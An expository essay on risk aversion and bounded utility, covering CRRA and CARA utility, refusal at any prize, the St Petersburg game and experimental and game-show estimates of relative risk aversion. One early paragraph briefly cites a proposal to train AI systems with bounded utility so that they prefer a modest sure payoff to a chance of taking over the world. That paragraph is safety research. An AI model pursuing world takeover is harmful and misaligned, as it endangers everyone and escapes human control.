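# Risk aversion over very large stakes as evidence for bounded utility

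## Utility functions, ceilings and what a refusal can show

Risk aversion is the tendency to prefer a sure amount of something to a gamble that pays the same amount on average. It is easiest to see when the stakes are large. Someone with a house and a pension will usually refuse to bet both on a coin toss, and may still refuse as the prize rises from millions to billions. Economists and philosophers have several explanations for this. One is that the person's utility is bounded above, meaning that the value of wealth to them has a ceiling, so no prize, however large, could make up for a serious chance of a serious loss.

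The question also matters outside household finance. A person, government or AI system whose utility has no ceiling should in principle accept almost any risk of ruin if the prize is good enough. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AI systems to have a ceiling, so that they would prefer a high chance of a modest payment to a lower chance of taking over the world.

Expected utility theory is the usual framework for these questions. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average of those numbers, weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Under the theory, the best option is the one with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents it as an account of how people should choose, and adds that economists often use it to describe actual choices.

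In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard method for deriving utilities from a person's choices. *What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), a philosophical paper, illustrates it with a person who prefers A to B and B to C. The method assigns C a utility of 0 and A a utility of 1. The person then chooses between B for certain and a lottery with A and C as its prizes. If the person is indifferent when the chance of A is three quarters, B has a utility of 3/4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, changes no choice.

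### Curvature, ceilings and satiation

Suppose a person's utility for wealth is the square root of the number of dollars. An even chance of $0 or $100 then has an expected utility of 5, halfway between 0 and 10. A sure $25 also has a utility of 5, so the person values the gamble at $25 (its certainty equivalent), although it pays $50 on average. This happens because the square root function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Going from $50 to $100 therefore adds less utility than going from $50 to $0 takes away. In general, the expected utility of a two-outcome gamble lies on the straight line joining two points of the utility curve. A concave curve runs above that line between the points, so receiving the average payout for certain has a higher utility than the gamble.

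Risk aversion and diminishing marginal utility (each extra dollar adding less utility than the last) are different ideas. Economists often treat them as the same because, within expected utility theory, an agent is averse to every fair gamble over money if and only if their utility function for money is concave. *What is Risk Aversion?* retells a story by the philosopher Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a favourite book and declines to swap it for an even chance of three copies or none. He declines because a second and third copy are worth next to nothing to him, not because he dislikes risk. Another person might make the same choice because they dislike gambling itself.

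Diminishing marginal utility does not imply a ceiling. Logarithmic utility has diminishing marginal utility at every level of wealth, but it has no upper limit. A function can also have a ceiling and show hardly any risk aversion over everyday sums. Forethought describes an agent with bounded utility that is about indifferent between $1,000 for sure and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, which is close to risk neutrality. Yet by the same formula, this agent would prefer a sure $700,000 to an even chance of any prize, even the whole universe.

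A ceiling also does not imply satiation, the point at which more wealth adds no utility. One example is the function w/(w + 1), with wealth w in millions of dollars. Utility is 0.5 at one million, 0.9 at nine million and 0.99 at ninety-nine million, and it keeps rising without ever reaching 1. An agent with this function would accept a riskless gain at any level of wealth. But with one million in hand, it would refuse an even chance of losing everything, whatever the prize. Losing has a utility of 0 and winning has a utility below 1, so the gamble's expected utility is below the 0.5 the agent already has.

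### The standard formulas

Most of the literature works with a handful of functions. The simplest is linear utility, u(w) = w, which describes an agent who cares only about the average payout. Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility, u(w) = ln w, in 1738 in response to the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble whose average payout is infinite. Both belong to the family with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

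u(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), with u(w) = ln w when γ = 1.

The coefficient γ measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows. Doubling a person's wealth cuts the value of the next dollar to a half at γ = 1, a quarter at γ = 2 and an eighth at γ = 3. Whether the utility function has a ceiling depends on how much utility each doubling of wealth adds. Under log utility (γ = 1), every doubling adds the same amount, so the total has no limit. At γ = 2, where the formula reduces to −1/w, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the sum converges, as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … does. The function has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1, and otherwise has none.

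The other common family has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA):

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw), with α greater than 0.

Here the ceiling is 1 for every value of α, and each additional fixed sum closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. Adding a constant to all the outcomes of a choice only rescales the exponential term, so the agent treats a given bet the same way whether it has $1 or $1 million in the bank. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with α = 0.01 per dollar. An even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38 to this agent, so it would take the gamble over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39. If the $100 prize grows without limit, the value of the gamble rises only to about $69.

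| Function | Ceiling | Utility at zero wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (γ = 0) | none | 0 |
| CRRA with γ between 0 and 1 | none | 0 |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | none | minus infinity |
| CRRA with γ above 1 | 0 | minus infinity |
| CARA | 1 | 0 |

When γ is above 1, CRRA utilities are negative and rise towards a ceiling of 0. The zero point is arbitrary, so a ceiling of 0 has no special meaning. The last column will matter as much as the middle one.

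### The refusal test

Call it refusal at any prize when an agent turns down a gamble with a fixed loss and fixed probabilities however large the prize becomes. For an agent that maximizes expected utility and always prefers more wealth to less, such a refusal is possible only if utility is bounded above. The proof takes a few lines. Let the agent have wealth w and face a probability p of losing L, against a probability 1 − p of winning G. Refusing means that

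p · u(w − L) + (1 − p) · u(w + G) ≤ u(w).

Moving terms across gives

u(w + G) ≤ [u(w) − p · u(w − L)] / (1 − p).

The right-hand side is a fixed number that does not depend on the prize G. If the agent refuses the gamble for every G, then that number is a ceiling on utility at every level of wealth.

The argument requires the utility of the loss to be finite. Under log utility, and under CRRA with γ above 1, utility falls to minus infinity as wealth goes to zero. An agent with log utility therefore refuses any gamble with any chance of losing everything, whatever the prize, even though its utility has no upper bound. A refusal to risk total ruin may therefore reflect utility that is unbounded below. Refusals are informative about a ceiling when the loser would keep some wealth, or when the utility of losing everything is finite.

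The inequality also implies that an agent with unbounded utility will accept any gamble with a finitely bad loss and a probability of winning above zero, provided the prize is large enough. Levy (2024) points out in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* that economists seldom worry about this because the required prize may be many times the world's total wealth, which Levy puts at roughly $10^15.

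The same observation limits what any real refusal can prove. Suppose a person with $10 million and log utility is offered a bet with an even chance of leaving them with one cent. Losing would divide their wealth by a billion, so they would accept only if winning multiplied it by at least a billion, to $10^16. That is more than everything on Earth is worth, so they would refuse any real prize even though their utility is unbounded. Refusing an even bet shows only that the utility gained by winning would be no greater than the utility lost by losing. Inferring a ceiling requires extrapolating beyond the largest prize offered.

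An agent with bounded utility will accept some risky bets, but Cox and Sadiraj (2008) prove in *Risky Decisions in the Large and in the Small* that there are others it will refuse however large the prize. Take any sum x. An even chance of x or an unlimited prize has an expected utility of at most the midpoint between u(x) and the ceiling. Because utility keeps rising towards the ceiling, some finite sum has a utility above that midpoint, so the agent prefers that sum for sure to the bet. The size of the sum depends on the utility curve. In one of their CARA examples (α = 0.29 per dollar), the agent prefers a sure $25 to an even chance of $22 or any amount, however large. Cox and Sadiraj call this implausible risk aversion, which is a fair criticism of that curve. With a much smaller α, the sure sum would be in the millions and the preference would seem far less strange.

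### Even bets for a share of wealth

CRRA functions make it simple to see where refusal at any prize begins, since only proportions matter. Let an agent face a coin toss that either takes away a share s of its wealth or multiplies its wealth by k. The agent is indifferent when

k^(1−γ) = 2 − (1 − s)^(1−γ),

or, under log utility, when k = 1/(1 − s). With log utility, then, doubling offsets losing half, and a hundredfold gain offsets losing 99%.

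At γ = 2 the condition becomes 1/k = 2 − 1/(1 − s). Doubling wealth now offsets only the loss of a third of it, and tripling offsets the loss of 40%. To offset a 49% loss, wealth must rise more than 25-fold. At a 50% loss the right-hand side is zero, so no finite k is enough. At γ = 3 this limit comes at a loss of about 29%.

| γ | Multiple of wealth that offsets losing a quarter | Multiple that offsets losing half | Smallest loss that no prize offsets |
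|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.67 | none |
| 1 | 1.33 | 2 | everything |
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 2.91 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.5 | no prize | 50% |
| 3 | 2.12 | no prize | 29% |
| 5 | no prize | no prize | 16% |

The last column follows from the formula 1 − 2^(−1/(γ−1)). Levy applies the same algebra to a more extreme bet, an even chance of falling from $1 to one cent, and finds that no prize is large enough to make the bet acceptable when γ is above about 1.15. Levy considers that result absurd and concludes that γ must be close to 1, though many published estimates are higher.

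Small differences in γ barely affect choices over ordinary bets but matter enormously when the stakes are large. To risk a quarter of their wealth on a coin flip, an agent with γ = 1 and an agent with γ = 2 require similar prizes, 33% and 50% of their wealth. If the possible loss is half their wealth, the agent with γ = 1 requires a prize equal to its wealth, while the agent with γ = 2 refuses however large the prize. The odds matter too. When the chance of losing is 10% instead of 50%, the agent with γ = 2 refuses every prize only if the loss is at least 90% of its wealth.

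### Maximum acceptable risk

For gambles that stake everything, CRRA utility with γ of 1 or more gives a useless answer as it stands, because a loss of minus infinity rules out any risk at all. The remedy is to give the loss of everything a finite utility and to put the zero point there. Let u(now) be the utility of the agent's present position and u(best) that of the best possible prize, both positive. An agent that accepts a probability r of losing everything, in exchange for the prize otherwise, gets an expected utility of (1 − r) · u(best) + r · 0. This is at least as good as staying put when

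r ≤ 1 − u(now)/u(best).

The right-hand side is the maximum acceptable risk. If neither utility nor the prizes have a limit, this maximum approaches 100% as u(best) grows. If utility has a ceiling, the maximum depends on how close the agent's current utility is to it. For the function w/(w + 1), with w in millions of dollars, the maximum for an unlimited prize is 1/(w + 1). An agent with one million dollars would therefore accept a risk of up to 50%, while agents with the same function and ceiling but nine million or ninety-nine million dollars would accept up to 10% and 1% respectively.

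*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) presents an economic model of how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. It arrives at the same formula, with social welfare under the two policies in place of u(now) and u(best). Jones sets the utility of death at zero and adds a constant ū to the CRRA function, because without it life would have negative utility when γ is above 1, and people would prefer to be dead. The constant is then the ceiling on utility, which a person would approach only as consumption went to infinity. In the simplest case, with γ = 2 and present consumption as the unit, u(now) is ū − 1 and the maximum acceptable risk is 1/ū. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how good life already is compared with death, as well as on γ, and choices between sums of money can't be used to infer how good life is compared with death.

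An agent with unbounded utility can be more cautious than one with bounded utility, because a ceiling restrains an agent only when the agent is near enough to it. Suppose two people each own $1 million and are offered all $10^15 of the world's wealth. The first has log utility, which is unbounded, with its zero at a wealth of $1. The ratio of the utilities of $1 million and $10^15 is then 6 to 15, so the maximum acceptable risk is 60%. The second has CARA utility, which is bounded, with α at one billionth per dollar. A million dollars takes this person only a thousandth of the way to the ceiling, so the maximum acceptable risk is 99.9%.

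### Utility and felt satisfaction

A ceiling on utility does not necessarily mean a ceiling on how satisfied a person can be, because the utilities come from choices between gambles. Bernoulli thought the utility curve showed how much money is worth to its owner. In the mid-twentieth century, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage held that it represents only attitudes to risk.

Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, show that a single utility function can reflect both the worth of money to a person and that person's attitude to pure risk. They imagine a second good, used only as a yardstick. The amount of it a person would swap for a given sum of money, with no risk involved, gives a function f for the worth of money. They then introduce gambles and require that the amount of the second good a person holds not affect their choices between money gambles. Utility must then have the form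 g(f(w)), where g captures the attitude to pure risk and is either a straight line or a CARA curve.

Suppose that the worth of money to someone is logarithmic, and so rises without limit, and that this person also dislikes pure risk, with coefficient α. Putting ln w into the CARA formula gives 1 − w^(−α), which is CRRA utility with γ = 1 + α. Any dislike of pure risk therefore puts a ceiling on the utility that governs this person's choices, even though the worth of money to them is unbounded. An agent with γ = 2 might be of this kind, with α = 1, or might be indifferent to pure risk and have a worth of money that itself approaches a ceiling. These two agents would accept and refuse the same gambles over money.

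## The St Petersburg game and the first argument for a ceiling

The idea of a ceiling on utility goes back at least to a letter of 1728 about a coin-tossing game. A bank tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and then pays the player. If heads comes on the first toss the player gets 1 ducat, on the second 2 ducats, on the third 4, and the payment keeps doubling with each extra toss. The game ends on the first toss with a probability of 1/2, on the second with a probability of 1/4, and so on, so every possible ending adds the same amount to the average payoff:

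½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

This sum is infinite. A player who cared only about the average payoff would therefore pay any amount to play once, even though half of all games pay 1 ducat and three quarters pay 2 or less.

The Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713, using a die. His letters, translated as *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), include a 1728 reply from the mathematician Gabriel Cramer, who replaced the die with a coin. Nicolas also sent the problem to his cousin Daniel in St Petersburg. The academy there published Daniel's solution in its journal, which gave the game its name. Cramer and Nicolas both assumed that no sensible person would pay even 20 ducats to play.

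### Cramer's cap and Bernoulli's logarithm

Cramer argued that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. A gigantic prize would please him no more than 10 or 20 million ducats, so he counted every prize above 2^24 ducats (16,777,216) as worth exactly that. The first 24 tosses then add half a ducat each, or 12 in total. From the 25th toss onwards the prize always counts as 2^24 ducats, so the remaining terms are ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which add 1 ducat and bring the value of the game to 13.

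The height of the ceiling makes little difference to this result. With a ceiling of 2^k ducats the game is worth k/2 + 1, so doubling the ceiling adds only half a ducat. The game would be worth 2 ducats only with an absurdly low ceiling of 4 ducats. Any believable ceiling can explain why the game has a finite value, but if utility is a straight line below the ceiling, it can't explain why people would offer only two or three ducats.

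Cramer also thought 13 was too high, and tried a second function in the same letter, the square root of the prize. The expected utility is then

½ × √1 + ¼ × √2 + ⅛ × √4 + … = 1/(2 − √2) ≈ 1.71,

and the sum with a square root of 1.71 is about 2.9 ducats. Cramer judged this closer to what people would really pay. The square root has no ceiling, so in his own letter the unbounded function did better than the bounded one.

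Daniel Bernoulli's paper of 1738 used the logarithm of the player's total wealth. To a player who starts with a ducats, the game is worth

(a + 1)^(1/2) × (a + 2)^(1/4) × (a + 4)^(1/8) × … − a.

For a player with nothing, this is 2 raised to the power ¼ + 2/8 + 3/16 + …, and since those fractions sum to 1, the game is worth 2 ducats. Bernoulli gave its value as about 3 ducats to someone with 10, 4 to someone with 100, and 6 to someone with 1,000. By the same formula, it is worth about 11 to someone with a million ducats, and a person would need around 300 billion for it to be worth 20.

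Logarithmic utility has no ceiling either. Bernoulli did hold that anyone who stakes their entire fortune on an even bet is a simpleton, "however great may be the possible gain", but under log utility the bet is foolish because ruin is infinitely bad.

### Menger's larger prizes

Since unbounded functions give the original game a modest price, a low price is not evidence for a ceiling. The argument for a ceiling came two centuries later, when Karl Menger, an Austrian mathematician, changed the prizes. Mattalia (2024), in *The Saint Petersburg Paradox and Its Solution*, works through the case of logarithmic utility. Suppose the bank pays e^(2^i) ducats if the first heads comes on toss i. The logarithm of that prize is 2^i and its probability is 1/2^i, so each possible ending adds 1 to expected utility, and the total is infinite. The first four prizes are about 7, 55, 3,000 and 8.9 million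 ducats. An agent with logarithmic utility would give its whole fortune, however large, for one ticket, and half the time it would be left with about 7 ducats.

The same method works against any utility function without a ceiling. Because utility grows without limit, we can always pick a prize for toss i with a utility of at least 2^i. Each possible ending then adds at least 1 to the game's expected utility. If utility has a ceiling, the method fails at the first toss where 2^i exceeds the ceiling, and no game can have an expected utility above the ceiling.

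The economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Aumann both concluded that utility must be bounded. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, reports Arrow's 1971 argument that utility must be bounded above and below if an agent is to avoid Menger's games and rank every possible gamble. Suppose one ticket is for Menger's game and another is for the same game with every prize doubled. Both have infinite expected utility, so an agent who maximizes expected utility has no reason to prefer the second, even though it pays more however the coin lands. A one-in-a-million chance of getting the first ticket also has infinite expected utility. If utility is unbounded below, turning the prizes into losses causes the same problem. According to *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences*, by Cox, Kroll and colleagues, Aumann argued that without a bound one can always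 construct gambles with counterintuitive values.

This argument is about consistency and hardly relies on observed behaviour. Nobody could test it directly, because the sixth of Menger's prizes is about 6 × 10^27 ducats, trillions of times the world's wealth even at a dollar a ducat. If the bank could pay no more than the world's wealth of $10^15, an agent with logarithmic utility and no other money would value the ticket at about $440. So an agent with unbounded utility can also behave sensibly in any version of the game that someone could really offer.

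The game is also a weaker test for a ceiling on utility than a gamble with fixed probabilities. Each larger prize is less likely, so a player may disregard it because it is improbable, however much they would value winning it.

### Tiny chances and doubtful payers

Nicolas Bernoulli himself gave that explanation. He told Cramer that people refuse to pay 20 ducats because they regard a larger win as impossible, and that how much pleasure millions would bring is irrelevant. A prize above 20 ducats requires at least five tails in a row, which has a probability of 1/32. Leaving those outcomes out gives five terms of half a ducat each, and so a price of 2.5 ducats.

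Cramer replied that he was looking for a reason he himself should not pay an infinite price, and did not claim to know why most people wouldn't. He also thought his solution was easier to apply, because he could ask himself how much wealth would be enough but had no way of finding the point at which a probability counts as zero. Nicolas admitted that a chance of 1/100 should hardly count for nothing if a chance of 1/99 counts in full.

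Later writers proposed thresholds anyway. The naturalist Buffon, as Neugebauer recounts, suggested ignoring chances below 1/10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the day. Daniel Bernoulli preferred 1/100,000. Under Buffon's threshold only the first 13 tosses count, and the game is worth 6.5 ducats. Under Bernoulli's it is worth 8. For the game to be worth two or three ducats, people would have to ignore chances of a few per cent, which nobody does when the outcome is death. If people do ignore small chances, the threshold must depend on what is at stake.

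Giving small chances less weight than they deserve is not enough to escape Menger, either. As long as every outcome keeps some weight, larger prizes can make up for the reduction. Only a cutoff, below which the weight is exactly zero, blocks his construction. (Prospect theory, in its later form, gives small chances extra weight, which makes the puzzle worse.)

The other old explanation is that the bank could not pay. Daniel Bernoulli at first thought the answer lay in how much money the other player had, but Nicolas was not persuaded. He asked how much a bank that had promised to play would have to pay to be released.

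Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008), in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, calculate that if the prizes start at $2 and the bank has 2^25 dollars, about $34 million, the average payoff is only $26. The calculation is the same as Cramer's, with a limit on the bank's funds in place of a limit on the value of money, so we can't tell from the price alone which limit a player has in mind. Disbelief that the bank could pay also has the same weakness as Cramer's ceiling. With a bank that owned all the wealth in the world, the original game, whose first prize is $1, would still be worth about $26.

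### What people bid

Discussions of the game often quote Ian Hacking's estimate, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, that few people would pay even $25 to play. Actual bids are far lower. Hayden and Platt (2009), in *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, gave 20 Duke University students $5 or $10 one week before the game, so that they would feel they were playing with their own money. Each student named the most they would pay, and the experimenters then drew a price at random. If the student's bid was higher than the price, the student paid the price and played. The median bid was $1.75, for a game that can't pay less than $1. Among 220 people who answered a hypothetical version, the median was $1.50, although one answer was $50,000.

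Hayden and Platt then varied the hypothetical game. Stopping it after 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 tosses changed the largest prize from $8 to $32,768 and the average payoff from $2.50 to $8.50, but the median bid was always $1.50 or $2. When the first prize ranged from 1 cent to $4, bids changed in proportion. When people could buy 10, 100 or 1,000 games at once, they offered more per game. Hayden and Platt conclude that people bid roughly the median payoff, which is between $1 and $2 for one game and is higher per game when people buy more games. Of the 254 comments people left, 105 were about the chances of particular outcomes. Only 8 mentioned something like a utility curve, and another 8 mentioned trust or limited funds.

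Neugebauer looked for the point at which larger prizes stop mattering. In one experiment, 361 people, most of them students eating at a university restaurant in Hannover, stated the most they would pay for a game with a maximum prize. In another, 233 economics students in Granada bid their own money in auctions where the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid and played the game.

| Largest prize | Chance of winning it | Average payoff | Median offer, Hannover | Median bid, Granada |
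|---|---|---|---|---|
| €16 | 1/16 | €3.00 | €2.00 | €1.10 |
| €32 | 1/32 | €3.50 | €3.00 | €1.58 |
| €64 | 1/64 | €4.00 | – | €1.50 |
| €128 | 1/128 | €4.50 | – | €1.94 |
| About €1,000 | About 1/1,000 | About €6.00 | €3.00 | €2.00 |

Offers rose when the maximum went from €16 to €32, but Neugebauer found no statistically significant increase at higher maximums and concluded that people ignore outcomes with a probability below 1/32. The Hannover offers were poor evidence of what people would pay, since only 19 of the 99 people who said they would pay €5 or more bought the game when the interviewer offered it at €5. The Granada bids involved real money and have a similar pattern, though their medians rise slightly.

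These results are strong evidence that a ceiling on utility does not cause low bids. A ceiling could produce such bids only if utility stopped rising at around €32, but students are not indifferent between winning €32 and winning €1,000. Doubt that the prize would be paid is no better an explanation, since a lecturer can obviously pay out €64.

Neglect of small chances fits the bids well, but so does a steep utility curve applied only to the prize. If a, the player's existing wealth, is set to zero, Daniel Bernoulli's formula gives the game a value of 1.92 when the largest prize is 16, 1.96 when it is 32 and 2.00 when it is 1,024. No experiment of this size could detect those differences. The value also changes in exact proportion to the first prize, and rises per game when there are many games, as in Hayden and Platt's data. They reject curved utility because it predicts the wrong responses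 to both changes. That objection is fair for utility over total wealth, but it doesn't apply if people consider the winnings separately from their other wealth. On that reading, an unbounded curve explains the bids without any neglect of small chances.

A larger survey casts doubt on the idea that people ignore small chances completely. Mattalia asked 1,465 students in Turin what they would pay for two versions of the game, one that paid nothing if heads had not appeared within seven tosses and one that had no limit. The average answers were €3.08 and €5.08. The games differ only in a 1/128 chance of winning €128 or more, which the students valued at €2 on average. Mattalia nevertheless concludes that people treat such chances as zero. The answers were hypothetical, a few large figures can pull up an average, and students who see the two games side by side may feel they ought to give different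 answers. Still, a rise of almost two thirds in the average is hard to reconcile with a strict cutoff at 1/32.

Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt asked for decisions at fixed prices. In Magdeburg in 2007, they offered 30 people nine bets, to be paid for with the participants' own money. Bet N allowed up to N tosses and paid €2, €4, €8 and so on, or nothing if heads never came. The average payoff was N euros and the price was 25 cents less, so someone who cared only about averages would have accepted all nine. One decision, drawn at random, counted for real. The share who accepted fell steadily as the bets grew:

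| Maximum tosses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest prize (€) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| Accepted | 87% | 87% | 80% | 63% | 53% | 43% | 27% | 20% | 17% |

The participants were clearly risk-averse, but a ceiling on the utility of wealth is unlikely to be the reason. A person with total wealth of only €4,000 and γ = 2, which implies a ceiling on utility, would accept all nine bets, because they could lose at most €8.75 and utility is almost a straight line over such small changes. The refusals must therefore come from either much stronger curvature than economists usually assume or something other than the utility of total wealth.

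### Losses and waiting times

When the game offers prizes, a curved utility function and neglect of small chances both lower its value, so low bids don't distinguish between them. If the rare outcomes are terrible losses instead, the two can have opposite effects, because someone who ignores those outcomes should find the game attractive.

Cox, Kroll and colleagues offered 15 students in Germany a series of coin-toss games. A student who accepted game n received n euros, then paid €2 if heads came on the first toss, €4 if it first came on the second, and so on, up to a maximum of n tosses. If heads never came, the student paid nothing. On average, a player would break even in every game. The longest game, with nine tosses, gave a 1 in 2 chance of finishing €7 ahead and a chance of about 1 in 500 of finishing €503 behind. A player who ignored every outcome less likely than 1/32 would value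 the nine-toss game at about €3.70 and accept it, as would a player who went by the median outcome. But 40% of the students refused the one-toss game, 47% the two-toss game and 67% the three-toss game, and refusals kept rising with the number of tosses.

Neglect can't explain that pattern, but ordinary risk aversion can, because the games have the same average and become steadily riskier. However, a 2009 working paper by Kroll and Vogt had already cast doubt on that explanation too, reporting that the paradox persists among risk-seeking people. Other researchers say the players in this experiment gambled with waiting time instead of money. Many people prefer to gamble over delays. If a curved utility function explained the low value of the St Petersburg game, these people's curve would bend the other way and they should want to play.

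Cox, Kroll and colleagues tested this preference directly. They had 36 students choose between gambles over how long they would sit in a laboratory cabin without a phone or a book. One gamble gave a wait of 30 or 40 minutes, the other a wait of 5 or 60, and the odds of the shorter wait improved from one choice to the next. Of the 36 students, 27 made risk-seeking choices, taking the 5-or-60-minute gamble even when its average wait was longer.

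Another 50 students faced the St Petersburg version. Half began with a wait of 10 minutes and half with 45. Accepting game n took n minutes off the wait, then added 2 minutes if the first heads came on the first toss, 4 if it came on the second, and so on. Accepting again left the average wait unchanged. Risk-seeking students should have accepted every game, and the longer games most eagerly. Instead, refusals rose with the number of tosses in both groups, much as they had for money, and nobody in the 10-minute group accepted all nine games.

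The longer games would also be popular if students neglected small chances or followed the median rule, since half the time the nine-toss game cut a 10-minute wait to 3 minutes. Students who doubted that the laboratory would really keep them for hours would also have had good reason to play.

Curved utility could still explain why students refused the longest games. The students who proved to be risk-seeking were choosing among waits of at most an hour, and they were not the same students who played the St Petersburg games. The worst result of the nine-toss game, starting from 10 minutes, was a wait of more than eight and a half hours. Someone might gamble between 5 minutes and 60 but dread a whole day in a cabin, and their utility curve would then bend one way over short waits and the other way over long ones. This explanation is less convincing for the five-toss game, where the longest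 possible wait from a 10-minute start was 37 minutes. Even if it is right, the curve would describe how quickly very bad outcomes get worse, and whether the utility of good outcomes has a ceiling would remain open.

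## Large gambles that people refuse, and the curvature they imply

Low bids in the St Petersburg game may reflect only how people treat small chances. Gambles with ordinary odds and life-changing stakes avoid this problem. Few laboratories can afford them, but television producers can, and researchers can ask about hypothetical ones in surveys. Researchers usually convert the choices into a value of γ, the coefficient of constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). Under CRRA, utility has a ceiling only when γ is above 1.

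### Double or halve

A person's coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1 if they would accept a coin toss that either doubles or halves their income for life, and above 1 if they would refuse it.

Someone who refuses a fair coin toss that would either double or halve their income gets less utility from doubling their present income than from doubling half of it. With CRRA utility, each doubling adds less than the one before only if γ is above 1. A person with log utility (γ = 1) is indifferent to the toss, and a person with γ below 1 accepts it.

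Smaller losses give further dividing lines. If the toss either doubles income or cuts it by a share s, the earlier condition for even bets becomes

2^(1−γ) + (1 − s)^(1−γ) = 2.

A cut of one third gives γ = 2, as before. A cut of one fifth gives γ of about 3.76, which makes the two terms about 0.15 and 1.85.

In *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity*, Barsky, Juster and colleagues (1997) used these gambles in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. More than 11,000 people answered in 1992. They imagined being their family's only earner, with a good job that guaranteed their current income for life. They then said whether they would swap it for an equally good job with an even chance of doubling that income and an even chance of cutting it by a third. Those who said yes next considered the same gamble with a possible cut of half, and those who said no considered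 it with a cut of a fifth.

| Largest cut the person would risk for an even chance of double income | Implied γ | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Half | below 1 | 13% |
| A third | 1 to 2 | 11% |
| A fifth | 2 to 3.8 | 12% |
| Less than a fifth | above 3.8 | 65% |

If these people have CRRA utility, it is bounded above for 87% of them. The largest group would also be extremely cautious about bigger prizes, since a person with γ = 3.8 refuses any gamble with a 50% chance of losing 22% of their income, no matter how much they could win.

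But the survey varied only the loss and always set the gain at a doubling of income. To test whether people would refuse the gamble however large the prize, a survey would keep the loss fixed and raise the gain to ten times current income, then a thousand times. The ceiling on utility comes from the assumption that the utility added by each further doubling keeps shrinking at the same rate.

Ordinary household budgets give a reason to doubt that assumption. Suppose someone earns $100,000, has fixed costs of $25,000 and has log utility over the rest. Halving their income divides what is left by 3, from $75,000 to $25,000, while doubling it multiplies what is left by only 2.3, to $175,000, so they would refuse the toss. They would still refuse it with a much higher income y and the same fixed costs c, because (2y − c)(y/2 − c) is always less than (y − c)². So a person can refuse to double or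 halve at every level of income even though their utility, ln(y − c), has no upper limit.

Savings shift the line between accepting and refusing in the other direction. If a person's other resources are worth as much as the job, the toss raises their total resources by half or lowers them by a quarter. The line is then at γ = 2, so some of the 13% who accepted could have a γ above 1.

The wording probably also made people look more risk-averse than they are. The safe option was the job they already had, so some may have refused the gamble because they dislike changing jobs, not because of the curvature of their utility.

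### A box with €1 or €100,000

In May 2005 Maria Grazia Rovai, a housekeeper, reached the last round of *Affari Tuoi*, the Italian edition of the game show *Deal or No Deal*. Her closed box held either €1 or €100,000, and she could sell it for €33,000. She refused the offer and won €1.

A choice like this puts an upper limit on γ. Suppose Rovai earned the average contestant's income of about €18,000 a year and treated one year's income as her wealth. Selling would have left her with €51,000, and keeping the box gave her an even chance of ending up with about €18,000 or €118,000. An agent with log utility would value the box at €28,000 and sell, so Rovai's refusal implies that her γ was below about 0.8. If she treated ten years' income as her wealth, her refusal implies only that γ was below about 3.2.

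In *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2010) combined the choices from 252 games. Each game began with 20 boxes containing prizes of up to €500,000. The contestant held one box and opened the others in batches, which removed their prizes from the game. Between batches, an official called the *Infame* could offer to buy the contestant's box or exchange it for another. He knew what the box contained and tended to offer more when it was valuable, so a careful contestant might learn something about its contents from his offers.

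Bombardini and Trebbi estimated γ under three assumptions about how contestants think, and let it vary across contestants along a bell curve. The last column below shows the share of contestants with γ above 1 under each curve.

| What contestants consider | Average γ | Standard deviation | Share with γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current offer and remaining prizes | 0.88 | 0.53 | 41% |
| Likely future offers as well | 1.19 | 1.05 | 57% |
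| Future offers and the hints in them | 1.37 | 1.28 | 61% |

The paper's 2012 published version summarizes the average γ as about 1. That is a useful description of how the typical contestant played, but it doesn't show whether their utility has a ceiling, because the estimates fall on both sides of 1. The assumption about wealth matters even more. All three estimates set wealth at one year's income. With ten years' income, average γ is between 3 and 4, and with no wealth at all it is 0.5 or less. One year's income fits the choices best, which suggests that contestants did not think of the prize as an addition to their lifetime earnings.

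The last round gives a simpler check because contestants choose only between an offer and a gamble on two possible prizes. Of 78 such decisions, risk neutrality (γ = 0) correctly predicts 35, log utility (γ = 1) predicts 54, γ = 1.8 predicts 59 and γ = 3 predicts 57. Contestants were clearly risk-averse, but γ = 3 correctly predicts only three more decisions than log utility, even though the two imply different choices over large gambles. An agent with log utility would accept a coin toss that could lose them half their wealth if the prize were large enough, while an agent with γ = 3 would refuse it at any prize.

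Contestants with no large prizes left were much less cautious. When the remaining prizes were all €25,000 or less, Bombardini and Trebbi could not reject risk neutrality. Log utility over a year's income is nearly linear across small sums, so a single curve can account for choices over both small and large prizes. This is relevant to Rabin's theorem on small and large gambles, which concerns people who refuse small favourable bets.

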